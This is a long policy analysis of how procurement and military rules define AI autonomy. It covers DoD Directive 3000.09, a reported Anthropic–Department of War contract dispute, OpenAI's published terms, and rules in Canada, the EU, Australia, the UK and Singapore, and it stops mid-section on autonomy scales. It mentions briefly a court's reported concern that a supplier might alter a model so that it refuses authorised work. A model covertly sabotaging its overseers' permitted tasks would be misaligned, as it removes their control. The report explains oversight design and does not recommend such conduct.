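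Because the final clause bases its scope on LLMs, it excludes some agents that the March draft would have covered, as the last row of the table shows. For example, a stock-control system that learns from past orders how much to buy, and places orders on its own every night, is an agent in every practical sense, even though it produces no text.

If a vendor adds an LLM to a purchasing system that doesn't otherwise use one, just to write a covering email for each order, the clause may apply to the product because the LLM receives the order details. The vendor could face duties about the LLM's accuracy, while the part that decides what to buy would remain outside the definition of an LLM. The agency could demand a record of the buying decision only if "agentic system" means the whole product, rather than just the part built on the LLM. GSA could settle the term's meaning in its formal rulemaking,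 which has not yet begun.

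## US military contracts and the definition of an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department has defined autonomy since 2012, twelve years before it started using Claude. It wrote the definition for weapons, partly to decide which ones need senior officials' approval. In 2026 the same idea appeared in disputes and contracts over AI models, as a limit on what the military may do with a supplier's product. Under an executive order, the department now also calls itself the Department of War (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

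### Directive 3000.09

The definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department last reissued in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Engaging a target means attacking it, so a munition that circles over an area looking for radars and dives at any it finds is autonomous.

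The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. These weapons choose and attack targets themselves, but an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. One example is a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and prioritize possible targets, and steer itself towards the selected one. For example, a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot selected is semi-autonomous.

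The 2012 version referred to a "human operator". According to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, the 2023 version drops the word "human". However, the 2023 version defines an operator as a person, so a second AI model can't be the operator.

The definitions overlap if the operator can change whether the weapon needs approval to fire. A weapon that normally waits for approval but can fire without it meets the autonomous definition, because that definition uses the word "can". It may also meet the semi-autonomous definition, which depends on what the designers intended.

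Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve every attack. A commander who decides where and when to release the radar-hunting munition has arguably exercised judgement, even though nobody approves the particular radar it attacks.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The original 2012 version required three senior officials to approve most lethal ones before development and again before use in the field. Supervised weapons that defended bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks could skip this review if they didn't select people as targets. The deputy secretary could also waive the review in an urgent case, except for the legal part. The 2023 version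 keeps the system of senior reviews and waivers, and Human Rights Watch has urged the department to limit the waivers.

The text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, and the department doesn't appear to have published a new version, although it may have issued one that drew little attention.

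### Software that recommends targets

Many functions that a weapon performs by itself don't make it autonomous under the directive. A drone can take off, navigate and avoid other aircraft without help, but it isn't an autonomous weapon if a person picks its targets. The definition focuses on selecting and engaging targets because those are the steps at which someone decides to use lethal force.

This leaves out software that only recommends. Suppose an AI model goes through drone video and intercepted messages and ranks 40 possible targets. An officer approves the top one, and a crew fires a missile at it. The missile is at most semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. The ranking software may not count as part of a weapon system, even if the officer would never have found the target without it.

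That is a large gap for language models, which are better suited to sorting information than to steering missiles. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans make the final decisions. If so, the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon wouldn't cover the AI tools, even if those decisions depended heavily on them.

CSIS would close the gap by treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing categories, which people often confuse with one another and with the newer term "agentic warfare". Tighter categories would help with the weapon whose approval setting can change. They probably wouldn't cover the ranking software unless the department also decided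 that ranking targets can count as selecting them.

The purchasing assistant isn't an autonomous weapon however it is configured, even if it orders missile parts without human supervision. The directive also excludes systems for cyberspace operations, so it would not cover an AI agent that broke into an enemy's network on its own.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's public usage policy has a general ban on weapons uses, but its terms for the military were looser. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that, by January 2026, the military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The department accepted these prohibitions for some time, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic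 a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". GSA's March draft for civilian agencies contained a similar licence. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" wording in all the department's contracts for AI services.

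Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the company is both dangerous and essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very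 close here."

The Department of War cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic told the appeals court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### Two designations and two rulings

There are two court cases because the department had designated Anthropic under two statutes. The case in Washington concerns a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and the one in California concerns a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

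Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing *Mobley v. Workday*, decided the California case largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The department remained free to choose another AI supplier.

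The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, and on 25 September it ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing national-security work that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

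The judges differed over how much weight to give the opacity of AI models in general. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The black-box argument therefore can't explain why the department singled out Anthropic without the further claim that the department couldn't trust this supplier.

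The Washington ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use for defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither of the rulings in Anthropic's cases depended on what counts as autonomous warfare, so they are little help to anyone drafting a definition.

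### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract. The department may use the AI system "for all lawful purposes", but the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also may not make other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules.

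OpenAI describes its red line as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract bans this only if the system directs the weapon "independently" and some rule requires human control in that case. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which isn't clearly the same as human control. The directive also allows some weapons to select and attack targets without further human intervention. For a weapon that has passed the senior review, the department could argue that the ban doesn't apply because its policy doesn't require human control of each attack.

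The surveillance terms became stricter after OpenAI first published them. The original wording barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, OpenAI announced an addition that forbids intentional use of the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also covers tracking people with personal data bought from companies. The addition still begins with a reference to applicable laws, but it names a prohibited activity, and the weapons clause has no comparable sentence.

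Besides relying on the contract, OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It argues that powering a fully autonomous weapon would require running the model on the weapon, which the agreement doesn't allow. The cloud-only restriction is a useful barrier for a drone that may lose its connection. It is a weaker barrier for a weapon with a reliable link, which could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre, and it doesn't block software that ranks targets on an officer's screen.

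The public can read the directive in full, but only the parts of OpenAI's contract that the company chose to publish. Anthropic's military restrictions are public mainly through court documents, and the court's account of the facts describes them without quoting the clauses, so it isn't clear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" is used in the directive's sense. Google and xAI also received department agreements worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Hegseth's January instruction applies to AI contracts generally, so it should cover theirs, but it is an instruction to officials and doesn't show what terms either company signed.

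### Limits that the department can change

If the department revised Directive 3000.09 to drop any requirement for human control over attacks in certain combat zones, a contract that simply prohibited lethal autonomous warfare would still prohibit it there until both sides agreed to an amendment. OpenAI's published clause would no longer prohibit it in those zones, unless a law or regulation still required human control.

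OpenAI disagrees, saying that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models must meet those standards even if the rules later change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording doesn't achieve this, citing Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on American contract law.

The contract's wording mostly supports them. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing AI before deployment. The sentence about autonomous weapons refers only to "Department policy", without a date. OpenAI could argue that the date applies to the whole passage. A court might equally conclude that the parties chose to fix a date only for the testing rules. An unpublished part of the contract could settle which reading is correct.

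The parties could remove the doubt by adding "as in force on 27 February 2026, regardless of later changes", or by copying the relevant rules into the contract. But this would preserve only the requirements of the 2023 directive, which already permits some autonomous weapons. A supplier that wants a person to approve every target has to put that requirement in the contract.

A contractual limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether the customer is following it. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude or switch off a model after delivering it. Its limits were, in the court's words, "purely contractual". OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker, but the company says it can check for violations itself because the models run behind its own software. A supplier with both a clear limit and a means of checking would be better protected than either company appears to be.

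### Who decides what is lawful and safe

Anthropic's case for its weapons limit was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He said the limits came from knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and that the company wasn't second-guessing the department's operational expertise. Anthropic also felt responsible for how others used its product. It said giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

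Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. This is its best argument against "all lawful uses", because a use may be lawful simply because legislators haven't considered it yet. For example, an AI system could combine millions of people's purchased location records in an afternoon, which might take an analyst months.

The department mainly argued that suppliers should not have authority over it. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and Michael's memorandum objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". According to Fox News, the department has said that it wants neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement. By that account, the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about whether a private company should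 be able to forbid them.

The department also worried about having to ask a supplier for permission during combat. Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar point for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. He argues that a supplier may decline the government's business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

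The word "veto" overstates the control Anthropic had. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department's argument is stronger against a limit with no end date. If the limit exists because today's models make too many mistakes, the contract could specify which tests a model must pass before the limit ends and who runs them. Such tests wouldn't resolve the disagreement over surveillance, because a more capable model would make that problem worse.

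### Seconds to approve

A decision-support system can satisfy most of these wordings while leaving a person very little to decide. Suppose an AI model recommends a target every 15 seconds. The operator sees an image and a confidence score, and a missile launches only if the operator presses "approve". The operator would make 960 decisions in a four-hour shift.

Under the directive, the missile system is semi-autonomous because a person selects each target. OpenAI's weapons clause probably doesn't apply, since the model isn't directing anything "independently". Its clause on other high-stakes decisions doesn't clearly apply either, because a person gave the approval. Anthropic's limit may not cover the system, depending on what "lethal autonomous warfare" means in the unpublished text. A contract for "all lawful purposes" allows the system as long as each use complies with the law of armed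 conflict, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets.

The table extends the comparison to military versions of the purchasing assistant's five configurations. The entries for Anthropic assume that its limit roughly follows the directive's definition.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's weapons clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: recommends targets, and a crew fires separately | Software may not be a weapon system | Probably allowed | Allowed |
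| 2: fires after a person approves each target | Semi-autonomous | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| 3: fires under a plan that a person approved | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan and current rules |
| 4: fires after a second model approves | Autonomous | Probably barred | Barred if current rules require human control |
| 5: fires unless a person stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably barred | Barred if current rules require human control |

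Configuration 3 is easier to classify here than it was for buying supplies, because the directive includes the phrase "specific target groups". An operator who approves an attack on four identified rocket launchers has selected a specific group. If the operator instead approves attacks on any armoured vehicle within a ten-kilometre square, the software selects the targets, so the weapon is autonomous.

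The best objection to the 15-second system under the directive is that its design doesn't allow an appropriate level of human judgement. But the appropriate level depends on the situation, and fifteen seconds may be ample for a missile heading for a ship and far too little for a man standing outside a house. The speed may also come from commanders who want more strikes per hour, rather than from the weapon's design.

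A reliance test would suit this system better because it would measure how far each decision rested on the model's recommendation. OMB memorandum M-25-21 uses such a test for civilian agencies but doesn't apply to national security systems. A supplier could propose one in its contract, along with a duty to show operators evidence other than the model's score and to record how long they took to decide and how often they refused the recommendation. The department would reasonably object to a fixed minimum decision time for defence against incoming missiles. The parties could exempt that use, as the 2012 directive exempted some supervised defensive weapons from senior review, and keep the minimum for attacks on people.

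## Procurement rules in Canada, the EU, the UK, Australia and Singapore

Governments outside the United States have mostly avoided setting a threshold for autonomy. Canada's binding rule covers almost anything that helps an official make a decision about someone, and the EU's model contract covers almost anything built on an AI model. Australia and Singapore have newer guidance written for agents, but it binds suppliers only if a buyer puts it in a contract.

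### Canada's "assists or replaces"

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and binds federal departments. It defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". A department that uses such a system to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment about a client, must assess its impact, test it for bias and tell clients how to challenge the result. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as refusing a permit.

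Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that "assists" an officer, so its scope doesn't depend on distinguishing a tool from an agent. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if the officer makes the final decision and the software only provides a recommendation, a score or a summary of the client's file. Nobody has to work out how much the officer relied on the output. Under Anthropic's usage policy, by contrast, an employer can probably have Claude summarise CVs without triggering the high-risk rules. OMB's high-impact test also has a narrower scope, because it requires the output to be a principal basis for the decision.

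The software doesn't need to use AI either. If a hiring manager decides that warehouse staff need a forklift licence, and a simple script rejects applicants without one, the directive probably covers the script because it automates a criterion the manager chose using their own judgement. If a regulation required the licence, the script would only be applying the law, and the directive wouldn't cover it. The Canadian directive can cover even a spreadsheet, whereas *Mobley v. Workday* contrasted software that takes part in hiring decisions with tools like spreadsheets, and a vendor whose software merely applied the employer's criteria looked like the maker of such a tool.

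Whether the directive applies depends mainly on the kind of decision. Ordering paper probably falls outside the directive in all five configurations of the purchasing assistant, because choosing the cheapest paper isn't a decision about a client. The guide also excludes cost calculations based on published prices. Ranking bidders for a cleaning contract is harder to classify, because clients can be businesses and a losing bidder could argue that the decision affected its interests. Screening applicants for a public-service job is clearly covered.

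The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It puts no duties directly on suppliers. But a department that buys proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it, so the contract with the supplier has to grant that right.

### The Canadian impact questionnaire

Because the definition is so broad, a department's duties depend mostly on its score in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions carry up to 169 points. The percentage score places the system in one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact, up to 25%) to Level IV (very high impact, 76% or more).

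Under the directive's 2023 text, systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, "the final decision must be made by a human". The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping this rule and adding that people must review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

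A department that screens job applicants with the purchasing assistant may use any of the five configurations at Level II. At Level III, configurations 1 and 2 are acceptable if the hiring manager actually makes the decision. The other three are not acceptable because rejections go out before a person has decided on each applicant, as in the screening example under Anthropic's usage policy.

A department's mitigation score can determine whether its system is Level II or Level III. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 out of 77) deducts 15% from its risk score. A screening system with 90 risk points has a score of 53%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision. Departments earn mitigation points for useful measures such as audit trails, privacy assessments and consultations,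 but none of these makes a person responsible for rejecting an applicant.

A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This favours a department that buys a hosted agent and knows little about how it works. The nine questions on the algorithm carry 15 points, so not knowing the answers could lower the score by up to nine percentage points.

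Departments must publish the results of this self-assessment, update them when the system's functions change, and be ready to produce evidence for their answers. From Level II upwards, outside experts must also review the system. The 2023 text required no expert review at Level I, so a department that scored a system too low could avoid the review most likely to catch the mistake. The 2024 proposal would have experts review the questionnaire as well as the system, but still not at Level I.

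### Canada's guidance on agents

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, defines agents as systems able to "perceive and act on their environment, often autonomously", in pursuit of particular goals. Its definition of "agentic AI" is less consistent. The main text includes systems made of "one or multiple" agents, but the glossary mentions only multiple agents, so a purchasing assistant that works alone meets only the main text's definition.

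The guide illustrates four levels of autonomy with software that schedules meetings. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for a person to approve. These two levels match configurations 1 and 2. At the third, the software schedules the meeting itself from a general instruction, and at the fourth it reschedules when people's availability changes. An assistant that reorders paper whenever stock runs low is close to the fourth level. Configuration 4 has no obvious place, because none of the examples includes a second model as reviewer.

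The guide doesn't attach separate duties to the levels, and its most useful rule depends on the agent's action. The design should include a review or confirmation step for any action that would change something in another system, such as sending a message or spending money, unless the action has a demonstrably low impact and is "trivially reversible". A department might let the assistant order 40 reams of paper unattended if the supplier allows cancellations for a day, but it should have a person confirm an order for 400 chairs. The rule appears under a heading about human checkpoints, so approval by a second model probably isn't enough.

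The guidance also recommends that if the employee responsible for an agent leaves, the department should pause the agent, deactivate it or formally transfer it to someone else. Otherwise a scheduled agent such as configuration 5 could keep buying for months under the authority of somebody who no longer works there. The guidance is not binding, but a department could include the same rule in its contract with the assistant's vendor.

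### The EU's "varying levels of autonomy"

Public buyers in the European Union can use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The clauses take their definition of an AI system from the EU AI Act. Such a system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions.

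"Varying levels" requires only some independence from people. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeat the Act's explanation of the phrase, which refers to "some degree" of independence from human involvement. A system that works only under full manual control has none. But as the law firm CMS explains in *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, the range includes software that independently produces an output from inputs a person typed in. The drafting aid in configuration 1 does this whenever a clerk asks it to compare suppliers.

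The inference requirement excludes more software than the autonomy requirement does. The guidelines exclude programs that only follow rules written by people, basic data processing and simple statistical predictions. A script that orders paper when fewer than 50 reams remain is therefore not an AI system, even if it runs unattended, and neither is a spreadsheet that predicts next month's paper use from last year's average. All five configurations of the purchasing assistant are AI systems because a language model infers what to buy or recommend.

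The model clauses do link oversight to autonomy, requiring oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The supplier must design the system so that people can, as far as is appropriate, monitor it, override its output and halt it with a stop button or similar control. Configuration 5 could meet this standard without anyone approving individual orders, as long as someone can notice a problem and stop the assistant.

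Buyers can make the clauses more precise in the annexes. In Annex B, the buyer specifies the "Intended Purpose", including the conditions of use. If Annex B states that a named employee approves each order, and the vendor later makes approval by a second model the default, the vendor has arguably changed the intended purpose. If nobody planned for this change in the original assessment, it is a "Substantial Modification" and the vendor has to assess the system again. If Annex B says only "purchasing office supplies", the buyer would instead have to show that the new setting affects compliance with the clauses. The vendor doesn't have to reassess the system when the buyer's own staff change the setting, because the duty covers only the vendor's modifications.

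The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* are voluntary and bind a supplier only as part of a signed contract. They carry a disclaimer that they don't reflect the Commission's official position. The light version, for systems that aren't high-risk, would suit an ordinary purchasing assistant. The full version would suit an assistant that screens job applicants, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use.

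In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells argues that the 2025 update made only minor changes and that its commentary gives buyers little help in fitting the clauses into a larger contract. This matters if the vendor's standard terms contain a different definition from the one in the clauses. The buyer would then need an order-of-precedence clause. Without one, the vendor might argue that its own terms make the customer responsible for "autonomous actions".

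Buyers still have a good reason to use the clauses now. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A city that signs the full clauses in January 2027 can therefore require logs, testing and a stop button eleven months before the first of these rules apply.

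### The Commission's position on agents

The AI Act doesn't define an AI agent, and the Commission took some time to explain how the Act applies to agents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, gave the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky the Commission's preliminary views, which raised the question of whether agents always qualify as AI systems, according to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. In April 2026, she said the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. She also pointed to the transparency rules for generative AI.

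The Commission has since given a clearer answer in its official FAQ. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note whose translated title turns "agents" into "brokers", summarises the reasoning. An agent typically combines a general-purpose AI model with some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. A vendor would have a weak case for arguing that configuration 5 has no interface because nobody talks to it. The Act gives a user interface only as an example of the components that turn a model into a system, and the scaffold supplies several others.

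The European Commission's FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as software that processes input from its environment and executes actions, such as function calls, that may affect or interact with that environment. By this description, a drafting aid is an agent if it searches a supplier's catalogue, but perhaps not if a clerk gives it a spreadsheet of prices. The label doesn't change the duties that apply, because the Act's rules cover AI systems and models rather than agents.

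The Act binds providers and users of AI systems whether or not a contract mentions it. Under its transparency rules, people who deal directly with an AI system must be able to tell that it is one. A purchasing assistant that emails a supplier's sales team would normally have to be identifiable as AI, even though the sales staff aren't consumers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other laws that may apply to the same agent, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. Most of these laws have their own scope, so whether the assistant counts as an "AI System" under a contract doesn't determine which of them apply.

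### Australia's clauses and addendum

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses for government contracts. Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* dates the second version to 17 March 2025. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*, buyers can use the clauses for bespoke AI systems and for software or cloud services with AI built in. All five configurations would therefore qualify. The government's wider AI policy uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, on which the EU's is also based, so autonomy is a matter of degree there too.

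The clauses are optional, and buyers are meant to adapt them to each contract. One set covers suppliers that use AI in their own work. In *The DTA's model AI clauses*, the law firm Mallesons recommends that all agency contracts for goods and services include at least the duty to notify the buyer of AI use. Under that duty, a removals firm that used an AI assistant internally to book vans for an Australian agency would have to disclose it, whereas the GSA clause normally excludes a contractor's internal systems. Mallesons warns that agencies must decide how detailed the notices should be. The firm could disclose only that it uses an AI assistant, or it could add that the assistant books vans without approval, up to $2,000 each.

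For hosted products, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* makes the buyer responsible for refining an off-the-shelf AI system and monitoring those refinements. If an agency rewrote the purchasing assistant's instructions or raised its spending limit, that might count as refining, and the agency would then have trouble blaming the vendor for the results. The contract should state whether "refining" includes changes to the approval setting.

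In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI. According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, the addendum describes systems that may "autonomously plan tasks, coordinate work, and trigger actions". It offers agencies best practice and leaves the standard's existing requirements in place. Agencies can keep a person in the loop, who approves actions beforehand, or on the loop, who supervises and can step in. Configuration 5 could meet the second option if someone watches the orders as they go out, but reading the log days later isn't useful supervision.

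### The UK's guidance and its data-protection test

Official UK procurement guidance deals more with disclosure than with autonomy. PPN 017, a procurement policy note, suggests questions that central government buyers can ask bidders about their use of AI. The AI Playbook for the UK Government (2025) gives departments ten principles, including meaningful human control at the right stages. Neither document sets a level of autonomy that triggers extra duties, and suppliers have no duties under either until a buyer includes them in the tender or contract.

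Data-protection law provides a firmer test, and it binds both public bodies and companies. Special rules apply to decisions that significantly affect someone and are based "solely" on automated processing of personal data. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, notes that a recital in the UK GDPR explains "solely" as "without any human intervention". LOTI also cites European guidelines under which the human's part must be meaningful, not a token gesture. Recitals are only indicative, and a literal reading of this one would let an employer avoid the rules by having someone click to approve a decision without considering it.

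The law firm Stevens & Bolton similarly concludes from draft UK guidance issued in March 2026 that rubber-stamping an algorithm's recommendation doesn't meet the standard. However, UK law now gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions if they tell people about the automation, let them ask for human intervention and give them a way to contest the result. An employer might therefore be able to run an applicant screener in configuration 5 lawfully in the UK, but Anthropic's usage policy would prohibit it unless the screener only applied a fixed rule.

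None of this affects the assistant when it buys chairs from a company, because the decision isn't about a person. A council that wants a human to approve its furniture orders has to ask for that in the contract.

### Singapore's limits on access and actions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It describes agents as systems that plan over several steps and act to reach a goal. That description covers the purchasing assistant in configurations 2 to 5, and in configuration 1 if it plans its own searches.

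Under the framework, an organisation should then limit what each agent can do by deciding in advance which tools, data and systems the agent can reach, what it may do with them, and when a person must approve. An agent in configuration 1 might have access to catalogues but no ordering tool. An agent in configuration 5 might have an ordering tool that works only with approved suppliers and up to $500 per order.

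Permissions are easier to check than autonomy. An auditor can see from the settings whether the assistant has an ordering tool, but would have to study how clerks behave to find out whether they rely on its advice. However, one permission can in effect grant another. Suppose a company removes the ordering tool but lets the assistant email suppliers to ask for quotes. The assistant could write "please send 400 chairs" and create a binding order, because contract law doesn't generally require an order to come through an ordering tool. The company would need to restrict what the emails can contain, or tell its suppliers that only orders from its purchasing system are valid.

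### The five configurations compared

The table shows how each instrument would treat the purchasing assistant. The Canadian directive and UK data-protection law apply mainly to decisions about people, so in those rows the assistant screens job applicants. In the other rows, it buys office supplies.

| Instrument | 1: drafts only | 2: person approves each action | 3: person approves plan | 4: second model approves | 5: scheduled, with limit |
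|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive, Level I or II | Covered, allowed | Covered, allowed | Covered, allowed | Covered, allowed | Covered, allowed |
| Canadian directive, Level III or IV | Allowed if the person decides | Allowed if the person decides | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Canadian guide: does it meet the confirmation rule? | Nothing to confirm | Yes | Arguable | Only for minor, reversible orders | Only for minor, reversible orders |
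| EU definition of an AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australian model clauses, if adopted | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| UK law: is the decision solely automated? | Not if review is meaningful | Not if review is meaningful | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore framework | Covered if it plans its own steps | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Who checks the classification

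Because these definitions are so broad, the important choice is how strictly to treat each system, and whoever makes it often has an interest in the result. In Canada, the department that wants to use the software scores it. Under the EU's full model clauses, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment by checking its own quality system, documentation and development process, but it must provide documentation that lets the buyer or a third party check its compliance. Before delivery, a buyer could use this right to have someone outside the project test whether the stop button works while the assistant is halfway through 26 orders.

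A promise to "follow Singapore's framework" sets no spending limit, because the voluntary framework leaves such limits to each organisation. The contract therefore needs its own list of permitted actions, like the authority table described earlier. Buyers should also cite a dated version of any guidance they adopt. The Canadian guide on agents may change regularly, and the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* describes the EU guidelines as non-binding and designed to evolve. The EU model clauses link to those guidelines in a footnote to the definition of "AI System" without fixing a version, so a vendor and a city that sign a contract in 2027 could disagree in 2029 about which version explains the definition.

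## Proposals to grade AI systems by level of autonomy

A definition with a single threshold either treats a purchasing assistant that needs a clerk's approval the same as one that buys on its own, or leaves out the first. Several researchers have instead proposed scales, so that duties could increase with autonomy. An organization buying an AI system might ask for an activity log at one level and a stop button at a higher one. Canada's guide on agents describes four levels but doesn't set different duties for each.

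### Driving automation as a precedent

The best-known scale is for vehicles. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (anywhere a typical driver could go). At Level 2 the driver supervises the system constantly, at Level 3 the driver must be ready to take over, and at Level 4 the system needs no driver under certain conditions, such as within one part of a city. SAE describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured". They reflect what the manufacturer intended, because no complete set of tests can verify them, so a Level 3 system stays at Level 3 even if the driver falls asleep. A maker's own statement can set the level, which is a known problem. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, warns that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised Level 2 systems and driverless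 Level 4 ones. A maker facing strict rules for Level 4 would have the opposite incentive, to declare Level 2. SAE also cautions that its levels impose no requirements and imply no judgement about performance, so anyone who attaches duties to them has to write the requirements and performance standards separately.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role that the user plays:

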